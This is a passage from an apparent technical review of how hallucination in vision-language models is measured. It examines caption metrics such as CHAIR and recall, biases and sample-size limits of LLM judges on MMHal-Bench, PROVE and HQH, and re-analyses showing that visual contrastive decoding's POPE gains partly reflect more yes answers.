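Changes in CHAIRs correlate much less with changes in caption length (0.21) than with changes in recall. Without one unusual case, AFTER on LLaVA-NeXT, the correlation with length rises to 0.38. CEI left InstructBLIP's captions about as long as before, but recall fell by 6.5 points and CHAIRs by 20.4. A model can write just as much while mentioning fewer objects, for example by describing the mood or lighting.

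With AFTER, LLaVA-NeXT wrote longer captions (216 tokens instead of 173), yet CHAIRs fell from 33.0% to 25.8%. Recall fell by less than two points, so the drop in CHAIRs is hard to explain by the model saying less. However, CHAIRi rose slightly, from 9.1% to 9.3%, so invented objects appeared in fewer captions but did not become a smaller share of all object mentions. AFTER's large gain on AMBER is not a fully independent test, because the method uses AMBER data to decide what to modify.

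CAAC lowered LLaVA-NeXT's CHAIRs from 33.0% to 30.0% and shortened its captions by 21 tokens, while recall stayed at about 65%, so it seems to have removed text that contained few correct objects. But the three-point drop is only 15 captions out of 500, which could be due to chance.

### Controlling for how much the model says

One control is to compare captions of the same length. Wu and colleagues did this for CAS, a method that shifts how much a model relies on the image compared with the text and its stored knowledge. They cut every caption to its first 64 tokens and recalculated CHAIRs:

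| Model | Full captions | Reduction | First 64 tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6% → 35.8% | 38% | 43.4% → 30.8% | 29% |
| Shikra | 61.0% → 44.0% | 28% | 41.8% → 32.0% | 23% |
| Qwen-VL | 50.8% → 38.0% | 25% | 30.4% → 28.4% | 7% |
| InstructBLIP | 52.6% → 36.0% | 32% | 38.6% → 28.2% | 27% |

Most of the gain remains on three models. On Qwen-VL it almost disappears, and CHAIRi is slightly worse than before. Truncation is a somewhat harsh test of CAS because, on some models, CAS intervenes more strongly later in the caption, where errors are more common. Truncation also does not ensure that the two captions mention the same number of objects. Wu and colleagues argue that CAS does not gain precision by losing recall, because F1 did not fall on full captions, but F1 can stay level while recall drops if precision rises enough. On AMBER, Cover fell on all four models,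 by 0.9 to 3.1 points. For LLaVA-1.5, Cover fell 2.7 points while Hal fell from 31.1% to 17.2%, a tradeoff most users would probably accept.

Sandhu and colleagues tested a method that retrains 32 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 attention heads, the components that control how much each part of the input influences each word. They chose heads that attended less to the image when the model mentioned invented objects. The training favored human MS-COCO captions over the model's own faulty ones and penalized object words whenever the heads attended little to the image. CHAIRs fell from 37.0% to 23.0%, but captions also shrank from 61.1 words to 29.6, and recall fell from 78% to 70%. The training encourages short captions because the human ones are short.

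With a limit of 64 tokens for both versions, CHAIRs still fell by 23%, from 28.0% to 21.5%. Sandhu and colleagues take this as evidence that cutting captions off doesn't explain the whole gain. But even under the limit, the unmodified model's captions averaged 49.5 words and the modified model's averaged 27.9. If the unmodified model's errors occurred at a steady rate per word, cutting its captions to 27.9 words would lower CHAIRs to about 17%, below the method's result. That comparison is a little unfair to the method, since a short caption written as a whole probably names more objects than the first half of a long one. CHAIRi fell by less, from 10.7% to 9.1%, which is within the baseline's margin of error.

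At 128 tokens the reported reduction is 58%, mainly because the unmodified model got worse. The modified model's CHAIRs fell from 23.0% at 80 tokens to 21.5% at 128. That cannot happen if the longer captions continue the shorter ones, so the runs probably differed in something besides the token limit. Training a random set of heads in the same layers did not lower CHAIRs, so the choice of heads matters, but the chosen heads might control how much the model says as well as how accurate it is.

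A minimum level of recall is a more direct control than a length limit. Zou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Residual-Update Steering for Low-Overhead Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision Language Models*, compared only settings that kept at least 95% of the unmodified model's recall. The effect is clearest for VISTA, an earlier method that steers a model's internal states toward information from the image. Guo and colleagues ran VISTA on LLaVA-1.5-7B with its recommended settings and no such minimum:

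| VISTA on LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIRs before | CHAIRs after | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, no minimum | 49.8% | 19.2% | 80.6% → 62.6% |
| Zou and colleagues, with minimum | 48.6% | 38.6% | at least 95% of the original |

The reduction shrank from 61% to 21%. The two groups' set-ups may differ in other ways, but much of VISTA's very low score seems to come from leaving objects out of its captions. In Guo and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5, the unmodified model and the five methods rank in the same order by CHAIRs as by recall. The relationship is weaker on InstructBLIP (a rank correlation of 0.77) and mPLUG-Owl2 (0.26).

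Zou and colleagues' own method, RUDDER, lowered CHAIRs on LLaVA-1.5 from 48.6% to 39.5% under the same rule. Even with a 95% minimum for recall, captions can say somewhat less. If recall starts at about 80%, it can fall by four points, and across Fazli and colleagues' 18 changes, a four-point difference in recall went with a difference of about nine points in CHAIRs, which is the size of RUDDER's gain on LLaVA-1.5. RUDDER's gain on another model, Idefics2, was twice as large (46.6% to 28.4%) and is harder to explain this way.

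Zheng and colleagues provide the clearest case of reducing hallucination without losing detail. Their method, HalTrapper, first lists objects that the model is likely to invent for a given image, partly by asking it to imagine what lies outside the frame, and then makes those objects less likely to appear in the caption. With greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRs fell from 52.2% to 41.6%, while recall barely changed (80.3% to 80.1%), as did length (100.8 to 100.0). On AMBER, HalTrapper also lowered Hal from 50.3% to 46.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 37.5% to 32.7% for Janus-Pro-7B, both newer models, while Cover changed by less than a point for each. A caption score can therefore improve because the model fabricates less, but readers need the recall figures to tell when that is the reason.

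An unusually poor baseline score can also create an apparent gain. Guo and colleagues' method, FADE, weakens a part of the model that they consider a source of language-based guesses. On InstructBLIP, it reduced CHAIRi from 38.5% to 14.0%. But three other groups (Fazli et al., Wu et al. and Zou et al.) measured between 12.8% and 16.8% for unmodified InstructBLIP with greedy decoding, so FADE's improved score is within the range of their baselines.

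### Gaps in the object labels

If a model correctly mentions a half-hidden person who is missing from both the MS-COCO labels and the human captions, CHAIR counts the mention as an error, and recall does not increase. Detailed captions are more likely to mention such objects, probably after the obvious ones, so missing annotations could explain part of the rise in errors toward the end of captions.

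The only available estimate of the size of these labeling gaps is indirect. Neuhaus and Hein found that 0.3% of the objects POPE chose at random and labeled absent were present. A typical image lacks about 77 of the 80 classes, so this rate implies roughly one missing label for every four images. If captions mentioned half of those objects, the gaps could add as much as 11 or 12 points to CHAIRs. The true effect is probably smaller because the human captions fill some of the gaps. The estimate is also uncertain, since the 0.3% comes from only about five questions.

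AMBER's fuller object lists should miss fewer of the objects in an image than MS-COCO's do. Changes in hallucination and coverage still correlate at 0.60 on AMBER, compared with 0.73 on MS-COCO, so missing labels are unlikely to be the main reason for the correlation.

### Is saying less a legitimate improvement?

Yue and colleagues consider some loss of recall worthwhile, because a more conservative model guesses less. They changed the training of several models so that it no longer discouraged them from ending their captions. MiniGPT-v2's captions shrank from 87.2 words to 62.2 and its CHAIRs fell from 38.0% to 27.0%, while its recall stayed at about 66%. The missing 25 words had evidently contained few correct objects that the rest of the caption did not already mention. The original LLaVA's CHAIRs fell by a similar amount, from 35.4% to 27.0%, but its recall fell by almost eight points.

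The right amount of caution depends on how much harm errors do. Suppose a false object does *w* times as much harm as a correct one does good. Then a model should mention an object only if its probability of being present is above *w* ÷ (1 + *w*). If errors are three times as bad, the cutoff is 75%. Someone who relies on captions because they can't see the image may want a high cutoff, but they also lose the most when the caption leaves out a car. CHAIRs gives no credit for correct objects, so mentioning an object can never improve the score, and a model that wrote nothing would get a perfect one.

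Caution is a real improvement for readers, who will meet fewer false statements in the shorter captions. It does not justify the claim, often made in papers on mitigation methods, that the model now makes better use of the image. Supporting that claim requires fewer errors at the same recall, just as showing better perception in a yes/no test requires fewer false yes answers at the same rate of correct yes answers.

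The comparison should also include simple ways of shortening captions, because a mitigation method that doesn't reduce hallucination more than truncation does, for the same loss of recall, has only made the captions shorter. Yue and colleagues truncated LLaVA-1.5-7B's ordinary captions at various points and, separately, made the end token more likely. Each change lowered both CHAIR and recall without changing the model's vision. Their own method reduced hallucination more than either change did for the same loss of recall.

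## What besides fabrication moves a judge's score?

A judge can mark an accurate detail as a hallucination if it cannot check that detail. *Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, ICCV 2025) gives an example from MMHal-Bench. Asked how many people were in a picture, a model answered four, two adults and two children. The judge, GPT-4, received text that gave the number of people but not how many were adults, so it accepted the count, called the rest false and gave a low score. In an example from GAVIE, the question was whether a buckle's width and height were 50, which makes sense only in image coordinates. The model answered that the size was hard to determine, and GPT-4 marked it down because the annotations gave the size as 19.

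In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) compared two models on the 96 MMHal-Bench questions and disagreed with GPT-4's scoring in 21 cases (22%), which gives a rough idea of how common scoring errors are. GPT-4 missed some hallucinations, flagged some correct answers as hallucinations and often underrated helpful answers.

Sun and colleagues had reported much better agreement, with GPT-4 and people giving the same verdict on 94% of the answers from the original LLaVA-13B and IDEFICS-80B. But Sun and colleagues had picked the questions because LLaVA hallucinated on them, so a judge that flagged every LLaVA answer would also have done well on that half of the comparison. Their check was also easier because it covered only whether an answer contained a hallucination, not how informative it was.

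Amirloo and colleagues then switched to GPT-4o, gave it the image as well as the text, and kept the prompt. They found that its verdicts were closer to their own. They had trained LLaVA-1.6-7B in 16 ways on pairs of better and worse answers, and they published average ratings from both judges. The table shows five of the 16, with the change from the unmodified model in parentheses:

| Training data for LLaVA-1.6-7B | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4o with the image |
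|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified) | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| RLHF-V, 5,000 pairs | 3.25 (+0.30) | 3.35 (+0.60) |
| POVID, 17,000 pairs | 3.16 (+0.21) | 3.07 (+0.32) |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 pairs | 2.92 (−0.03) | 3.00 (+0.25) |
| POVID mixed with the model's own answers | 2.83 (−0.12) | 3.10 (+0.35) |
| The model's own answers, which it ranked itself | 2.52 (−0.43) | 2.72 (−0.03) |

Seven of the 16 trained versions beat the unmodified model when GPT-4 rated them, and 14 did when GPT-4o rated them. The two judges mostly agreed on the order of the trained versions, with a correlation of 0.89. But GPT-4o rated the unmodified model 0.20 lower than GPT-4 did, and the trained versions 0.07 higher on average. Every gain is measured against the unmodified model's score, so this shift turned seven apparent losses into gains. The judges also differed in their access to the image, so the results can't show whether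 the change of model or the change in access mattered.

### Judges that reward detail

A judge that receives the image may still make little use of it. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two answers about an image and counted how often the models chose the answer people preferred. On one test set, GPT-4o matched people's choices 66.5% of the time when given the image and 65.5% without it. On another, the figures were 61.1% and 57.9%.

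The judges mostly favoured the more informative answer. On the first test set, GPT-4o agreed with people in 85.3% of cases where they preferred the more informative answer, but in only 26.3% where they preferred the less informative one. In one example, a judge chose an answer that invented a name for a park over one that correctly left the park unnamed. When asked the question directly, the same model answered that the image did not show the name.

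Length explains only part of this, since GPT-4o's gap shrank only from 59 points to 45 when the two answers were about equally long. The judge also had instructions to consider depth and level of detail, which encourage the bias, and people may have preferred some of the less informative answers simply because they were concise. These are choices between pairs of answers, so they don't translate directly into errors in a hallucination rate.

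Preferences for length also differ between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on text answers with added filler. Three, including Llama, preferred the padded answers, Claude preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Replacing a judge could therefore change which models benefit from writing more. A judge's preferences could also make scores correlate across benchmarks that share it, which is one possible source of the format effect in Desai and colleagues' text benchmarks.

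### Helpfulness and truth on one scale

MMHal-Bench's combined rating can be split into two parts: 0 to 3 points for informativeness and another 3 if the answer contains no hallucination. (The third informativeness point, for good analysis, is available only to answers without hallucination.) Averaged over all answers, this gives:

- average rating = average informativeness + 3 × (1 − hallucination rate)

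Readers can use this formula to calculate informativeness from any paper that reports both the average rating and the hallucination rate. When Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA-SFT+ on human preferences, its average rating rose but its hallucination rate did not fall. By the formula, its informativeness rose from about 0.77 to 1.09, which accounts for the whole gain in rating.

Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can also score well. A model that answered every question with "I can't tell" should score 3 each time, with a hallucination rate of zero, because the prompt accepts expressions of uncertainty. It would beat the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B, which averages 2.22 with a hallucination rate of 57%, according to *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026).

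Caution may have contributed to one of the gains in the table above. Training on 5,000 RLHF-V pairs gave LLaVA-1.6-7B its best ratings from both judges, but its object recall in captions fell from 68.1% to 64.7%. Its score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general helpfulness that GPT-4 also grades, fell from 80.9 to 72.1. By contrast, Sun and colleagues found that an ordinary version of preference training raised LLaVA-Bench from 86.3 to 93.4 but left the MMHal-Bench average at 1.8. They think the model had learned to write longer answers because the reward model used in training scored those higher.

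### PROVE: checking each claim

Prabhu and colleagues built PROVE to score helpfulness and truthfulness separately. It starts from 5,000 images with human captions averaging 136 words. A language model turns each caption into a scene graph of about 41 entries, which list the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. GPT-4o then uses the graph to write questions and answers, each with a short program that looks up the answer. For "What color are the planes on the concrete?", the program finds the planes in the graph and returns "blue and white".

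Prabhu and colleagues discarded a question if its program failed (18.3%) or returned a different answer (9.8%). They then removed about half of the rest for faults such as being trivial, ambiguous or unsupported by the image, which left 10,600 questions. The programs confirm only that an answer matches the caption, but people who checked 170 of the questions against the images judged 98.2% of the answers correct.

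To score a response, a language model breaks it into the same kind of entries:

- helpfulness = entries in the correct answer that the response also contains ÷ all entries in the correct answer
- truthfulness = entries in the response that the scene graph or the image supports ÷ all entries in the response

PROVE's helpfulness score leaves out anything the question already stated. For its truthfulness score, a program that locates objects in images checks the answer against the picture as well as the caption, since even a long caption omits some things. If a model correctly answers that there are "four labradoodle puppies", a judge with a caption that doesn't mention the breed may penalize it, while PROVE gives it full marks on both scores.

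The matching is lenient because it compares entries by how similar their wording is. In one published example, a pocket watch shows 8:30. GPT-4o said it showed about 10:10 and still got 75.3 for truthfulness.

Across the 12 models that Prabhu and colleagues tested, helpfulness and truthfulness correlated at only 0.1. GPT-4o was the most helpful (57.9) and fairly truthful (85.7). LLaVA-1.5-7B, which gave less detailed answers, was the most truthful (87.3) but less helpful (50.5). InternVL2-26B was second in helpfulness and last in truthfulness. The correlation doesn't establish the trade-off that Prabhu and colleagues describe, because its 95% interval runs from −0.50 to 0.64. Dropping one weak model, Qwen2-VL-2B, changes it to −0.25. Still, the results make it unlikely that a scale dominated by helpfulness could substitute for a measure of truthfulness.

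PROVE's truthfulness score correlates with human ratings at 0.57, compared with 0.20 to 0.32 for three judge models. Those judges were small (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and a specialized 7-billion-parameter model), so a stronger one might do better. PROVE also overestimates truthfulness by 11% on average, about twice the gap between the most and least truthful models. Its ranking of models is sound only if this error is similar for every model.

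### HQH: two narrower tasks for the judge

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept the judge in *Measuring the Measurers*, the revised version of their study of benchmark quality, but stopped using it to rate answers. Their benchmark, HQH, has 4,000 questions about Visual Genome images, with 500 in each of eight categories: object existence, number, colour, actions, spatial relations, comparisons, surroundings and printed text. GPT-4o first decides whether the main answer matches the correct one, then counts any extra claims that contradict the image. A response is classed as hallucinated overall if its main answer is wrong or any extra claim is false.

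With the same judge model, HQH's hallucination rates correlate with human judgment at 0.96 across models, compared with 0.75 for MMHal-Bench and 0.79 for GAVIE. The higher correlation therefore can't come from a better judge. It probably comes from the simpler tasks, and perhaps also from questions with short, definite answers.

| Model | Main answer wrong | False extra claims per answer | Hallucinated overall |
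|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 0.22 | 37.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.0% | 0.25 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 40.1% | 0.04 | 40.3% |
| GLM-4V-9B | 32.1% | 0.44 | 42.2% |
| MiniCPM v2.5 | 38.0% | 0.35 | 52.5% |

GLM-4V-9B nearly matched the best model on main answers, but it added nearly one false claim for every two answers. MiniCPM got slightly more main answers right than Qwen-VL-7B but had a much higher overall hallucination rate, because Qwen-VL-7B added almost nothing beyond its main answers.

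A small change to the prompt can affect how much a model adds to its answer. MiniGPT-v2 accepts a tag that marks a request as a question to answer. With the tag, its false extra claims fell from 0.68 per answer to 0.04, while its wrong main answers fell only from 67.5% to 62.2%. Most of the drop in false extra claims probably came from the model writing less.

HQH counts every wrong main answer as a hallucination, including a miscount or a misread sign. Its formula also counts "I can't tell", because that doesn't match the correct answer, but the answer is acceptable under MMHal-Bench's prompt. A model that began to answer "I can't tell" more often could therefore score better on MMHal-Bench and worse on HQH. HQH's main-answer rate is also close to ordinary accuracy on visual questions, so it should track general visual ability.

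### Different judges, same answers

*Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) used three judges to decide whether answers about satellite and aerial images contained hallucinations. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max each matched the other two judges' shared verdict more than 90% of the time, with a kappa above 0.80 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). These figures somewhat overstate the agreement because they leave out answers on which the other two judges disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

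In *HALP* (2026), a GPT-4 judge matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 answers about images. For comparison, in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), two people who labelled 300 answers to text questions agreed on 90% of them.

Judges can disagree far more on longer advice. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) had five judges check 400 text answers about dental hygiene, half from Qwen3-8B and half from Granite-4.1-8B. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged hallucinations in 21.5% of the Granite-4.1-8B answers, while Granite-4.2-30B flagged them in 3.5%. All five judges flagged Qwen's answers more often, by 17.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and by 1 to 3.5 points for the others. No expert checked the answers, so GPT-6.1 Sol may have caught hallucinations that the other judges missed, or it may have flagged more answers that had none.

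This matters for MMHal-Bench because papers now use different judges for it. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* uses a GPT-4 version from June 2023, *CHASD* (2026) uses GPT-4o with the original prompt, and *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5. Each paper can compare its method with its own baseline, but hallucination rates can't be fairly compared across these papers. Results from Amirloo and colleagues show that even whether a method appears to raise or lower the score can depend on the judge.

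### Ninety-six questions

MMHal-Bench is also small enough for chance to produce sizable gains. If a model's hallucination rate is *p*, the standard error from the choice of questions is:

- √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ 96)

*Aligning with Your Own Voice* and *DA-DPO* (2026) both report a rate of 57% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The standard error at that rate is 5.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 67%.

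A comparison before and after a mitigation method is more precise, because both versions answer the same questions and only changed verdicts matter. Suppose the method fixes 17 hallucinated answers and introduces hallucinations into 7 others. The rate falls by 10 answers, or 10.4 points, with a standard error of:

- √(17 + 7 − 10² ÷ 96) ÷ 96 = 5.0 points

The 95% interval for the reduction is 0.6 to 20 points, so even a 10-point drop is only just distinguishable from chance. Rerunning the judge adds some noise. If a quarter of the verdicts change, as they did here, measuring a reduction to within 5 points would take about 380 questions.

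Many reported gains are no larger than this. A 10-point drop in the hallucination rate adds 0.3 to the average rating if informativeness stays the same. Of the 16 trained versions of LLaVA-1.6-7B, six gained more than 0.30 by GPT-4o's ratings, but none did by GPT-4's. Some gains are too large to be chance. Amirloo and colleagues quote a rating of 3.06 for LLaVA-1.5-7B after training on RLAIF-V, a set of AI-generated preferences, compared with the unmodified model's usual rating of about 2.2. But those figures come from different research groups, which may have used different versions of the judge.

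Results for single question types are much less certain. *Prefill-Time Intervention* reports a score for each of the benchmark's eight types, which have 12 questions each. If one answer goes from a 2 to a 5, the average for its type rises by 0.25.

### The case for judges

Judges can assess attributes, relations and unusual objects in whatever a model writes, which neither CHAIR nor yes/no questions can do. A score based only on objects can miss differences between models. On HQH, Qwen-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B had similar error rates on questions about the existence and number of objects (52.6% and 50.9%), but different rates on questions about whole scenes, such as spatial relations and printed text (38.6% and 55.8%). PROVE assesses the same things without using a judge's grade, but it relies on other models to break up the answers and check them against the image.

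Better procedures can also make judges more accurate. Zou and colleagues had the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrections into one reference answer, and then compare the original answers with it. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. In cases where people preferred the less informative answer, agreement rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below half.

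## Did contrastive decoding reduce fabrication or change how models answer?

Several groups have rerun the mitigation method visual contrastive decoding (VCD) on both yes/no questions and captions, so it is a good test of whether a gain on POPE means less fabrication. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, designed it for models that rely on familiar associations instead of the image. As they added noise to a picture of a black banana, the model gave less probability to "black" and more to "yellow" and "green". They reasoned that subtracting the predictions for a noisy image would remove this bias.

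VCD takes five steps for each token the model produces:

1. Run the model on the original image and record its score for every possible token.
2. Add random noise to the image in many small steps (999 for POPE, 500 for the other benchmarks) and run the model again with the same text.
3. Combine the two: new score = (1 + α) × original score − α × noisy score. Leng and colleagues set α to 1.
4. Discard every token whose probability with the original image is less than a tenth of the most probable token's.
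5. Choose among the remaining tokens using the new scores.

The discard rule in step 4 is a safeguard. Predictions for a noisy image still follow grammar and common sense, so subtracting them could make nonsensical output more likely.

With yes/no questions, what matters is how far the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no". Call this lead *m* for the original image and *n* for the noisy one. With α at 1:

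- new lead = 2*m* − *n*

Doubling *m* never changes its sign, so only subtracting *n* can change the answer. Suppose the model favors no (*m* = −0.8, or a 31% chance of yes), and favors it more strongly when noise hides the object (*n* = −2). The new lead is 2*m* − *n* = −1.6 + 2 = 0.4, so the answer becomes yes. If *n* were −2 for every question, VCD would only lower the threshold for answering yes.

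### The first gains

Leng and colleagues reported higher POPE accuracy with contrastive decoding for all three models they tested. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MS-COCO images, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 87.7% in the random setting, from 81.9% to 85.4% in the popular setting and from 79.0% to 80.9% in the adversarial setting. Across three image collections, the largest gains were 5.8 points in accuracy and 7.4 points in F1.

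They also published recall, which together with accuracy gives the false-yes rate. These are the adversarial results:

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False-yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.0% → 80.9% | 72.8% → 83.3% | 14.8% → 21.5% |
| Qwen-VL | 82.3% → 84.3% | 72.6% → 82.1% | 8.1% → 13.5% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 75.8% → 79.6% | 79.0% → 79.4% | 27.4% → 20.3% |

With VCD, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL more often said that absent objects were present, in the random and popular settings as well. Their accuracy rose because they denied fewer objects that were present. Only InstructBLIP fabricated fewer objects. Leng and colleagues noted that LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL improved through recall and InstructBLIP through precision, but they presented all three gains as reductions in hallucination.

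### More yes answers

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), Yin, Si and Wang reran VCD with greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen-VL-7B. In the random setting on MS-COCO, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% and its yes-rate from 39.2% to 46.4%. Those figures imply that the false-yes rate rose from 2.1% to 7.8%, and that the model made about 130 fewer omissions and 85 more fabrications over 1,500 present and 1,500 absent objects. A greedy-decoding comparison in the supplement to the original VCD paper gives nearly the same false-yes rates, 2.1% and 7.6%.

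VCD raised the false-yes rate for all three models in all three settings. Its effect on accuracy depended on how often the model said yes without it. On MS-COCO, the models said yes too rarely, so making them say it more often improved accuracy in many cases. On the other two image collections, A-OKVQA and GQA, the two LLaVA models were better balanced or already said yes too often, and VCD lowered their accuracy in all 12 comparisons.

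Yin and colleagues traced the shift to the noisy image. When LLaVA-1.5-7B saw only noisy versions of the MS-COCO images, it answered yes to just 28.2% of the random questions. Its recall was about 55%, and its false-yes rate was 1.5%, slightly lower than with the clear image. In this test, the noise mostly made the model miss objects rather than bringing out fabrications as intended. Subtracting the noisy-image predictions, which lean toward no, pushes the answers toward yes.

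Yin and colleagues built two sham methods that only favour yes, to show how little a POPE gain can mean. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other forces a yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MS-COCO with greedy decoding. Recall is the same in both settings, apart from rounding.

| Method | Recall | Accuracy, random | False-yes, random | Accuracy, adversarial | False-yes, adversarial |
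|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 87.1% | 2.1% | 83.6% | 9.0% |
| VCD | 85.0% | 88.6% | 7.8% | 81.9% | 21.2% |
| Prompt to prefer yes | 77.8% | 87.6% | 2.6% | 83.7% | 10.3% |
| Forced yes on close calls | 83.8% | 89.6% | 4.6% | 83.6% | 16.5% |

For this model, VCD was worse than lowering the threshold to force a yes on close calls, which gave almost the same recall with clearly fewer fabrications. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the prompt beat VCD in the random setting (90.2% against 89.2%).

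Qwen-VL is a partial exception. VCD and the prompt raised its recall to about the same level (78.3% and 78.8%), but VCD produced fewer false yeses in the random setting (2.9% against 4.2%) and in the other two settings. The difference is only about 20 answers per setting, but it suggests that VCD did more than shift the threshold on this model. Yin and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they call the gains "entirely unrelated" to mitigating hallucination.

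### What the discard rule does

Leng and colleagues sampled answers in the main experiments, both with and without VCD. Sampling adds errors on yes/no questions. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B is asked about a cell phone that is not in the image, and it gives "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no" 91.2%. Greedy decoding always answers "no", which is correct, while sampling answers "yes" about once in eleven tries. The discard rule removes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%. When "yes" and "no" are the only candidates, the rule removes either one if its probability is below one in eleven, so sampling becomes much more like greedy decoding.

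Yin and colleagues therefore tested sampling with the discard rule but no subtraction. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MS-COCO, with greedy decoding for comparison:

| Method | Accuracy, random | False-yes, random | Accuracy, adversarial | False-yes, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 83.6% | 6.2% | 80.2% | 13.0% |
| Sampling with the discard rule | 85.4% | 4.4% | 81.8% | 11.5% |
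| Sampling with VCD (rule and subtraction) | 87.8% | 8.6% | 81.1% | 21.8% |
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 2.1% | 83.6% | 9.0% |

The rule alone reduced fabrications and raised recall by about two points. Adding the subtraction raised recall by another nine points and roughly doubled the false-yes rate. In the adversarial setting, the rule alone was more accurate than the full method.

In Yin and colleagues' figures, the rule accounts for a smaller share of the gains than they conclude. They attribute nearly all of the gains to it, but on GQA images the rule alone gave between half and nine tenths of VCD's gain, depending on the model and setting. In the random setting on MS-COCO, it gave less than half (1.8 of 4.2 points), and most of the rest came from the extra yes answers.

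The original paper's results hint that the discard rule is important. Leng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on MME, a general benchmark of perception and reasoning, and varied the two settings separately. Raising the subtraction strength from 0.25 to 1 barely changed the perception score (1,322 to 1,341). Making the discard rule stricter, so that a token needed at least half the top probability to be kept, raised the score from 1,341 to 1,474. Yin and colleagues report 1,475 for plain greedy decoding but don't name the model.

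The discard rule also matters for other contrastive methods. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced ICD, which keeps the image clear and subtracts the model's predictions under a misleading instruction, such as "You are a confused object detector". When Yin and colleagues ran ICD on LLaVA-1.5-7B, its scores were identical to those of the discard rule alone in all six MS-COCO and A-OKVQA settings, so the subtraction seems to have had no effect there. ICD was made for models such as InstructBLIP, which, unlike LLaVA-1.5, have a component that lets the instruction influence which visual features reach the language model.

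In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested VCD, ICD and two later methods, SID and AvisC, with and without the rule on LLaVA-1.5-7B. With the rule on, all four had higher F1 on POPE and fewer hallucinated objects in AMBER captions. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) attributes all of the improvement in free-form text to the rule.

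### Do other groups find the same shift?

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in the adversarial setting on MS-COCO. *BTS* (Shin, 2026) used 500 noise steps and a subset of 2,400 questions. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (Tong, Xia and Zhou, 2025) ran VCD to compare it with its own method.

| Source | Decoding | Recall | False-yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|
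| Leng and colleagues | sampling | 72.8% → 83.3% | 14.8% → 21.5% |
| Yin and colleagues | sampling | 73.4% → 84.0% | 13.0% → 21.8% |
| Yin and colleagues | greedy | 76.2% → 85.0% | 9.0% → 21.2% |
| Shin | greedy | 78.7% → 79.6% | 11.7% → 18.2% |
| Tong and colleagues | sampling | 72.6% → 68.0% | 14.5% → 11.3% |

Chen and colleagues pooled the three settings and also found a shift toward answering yes. Recall rose from 74.4% to 76.6% and the false-yes rate rose from 8.1% to 10.4%, so accuracy stayed at 83.1%.

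Tong and colleagues found the opposite, with fewer yes answers, both correct and incorrect, and slightly lower accuracy. Their baseline for LLaVA-1.5 is almost identical to the original one, so the difference must lie in how they ran VCD. They also report a baseline accuracy of about 45% for Molmo-7B, a newer model, on a test where guessing gives 50%, which suggests that the program misread some of its answers.

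Some papers repeat old figures without rerunning the method, so the repeated figures add no independent support. The VCD scores for InstructBLIP in Wang and colleagues' paper and those for LLaVA-1.5 in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) match the originals to the second decimal place.

### A test without a yes

A multiple-choice question avoids the problem of yes answers. Chen and colleagues showed models 2,000 MS-COCO images and asked which of five objects was visible in each, where one was present and four were absent. They then checked whether the subtraction raised the present object's score relative to the average score of the absent ones. They took these scores before applying any discard rule.

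VCD shifted LLaVA-1.5-7B toward the present object on only 41.6% of the images. It corrected 62 wrong answers but made 100 correct ones wrong, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. Tripling the strength of the subtraction lowered accuracy further, to 63.3%. Accuracy also fell on LLaVA-1.5-13B and on both sizes of InstructBLIP. These drops are stronger evidence against VCD than the POPE results, because neither a preference for yes nor the discard rule can explain them.

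Other kinds of subtraction did much better on the same questions. AvisC subtracts the predictions the model makes when given only the parts of the image that receive unusually high attention. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it favoured the object that was present on 98.3% of images and raised accuracy to 83.1%. Contrastive decoding therefore does not always fail as VCD did.

### One method, two formats

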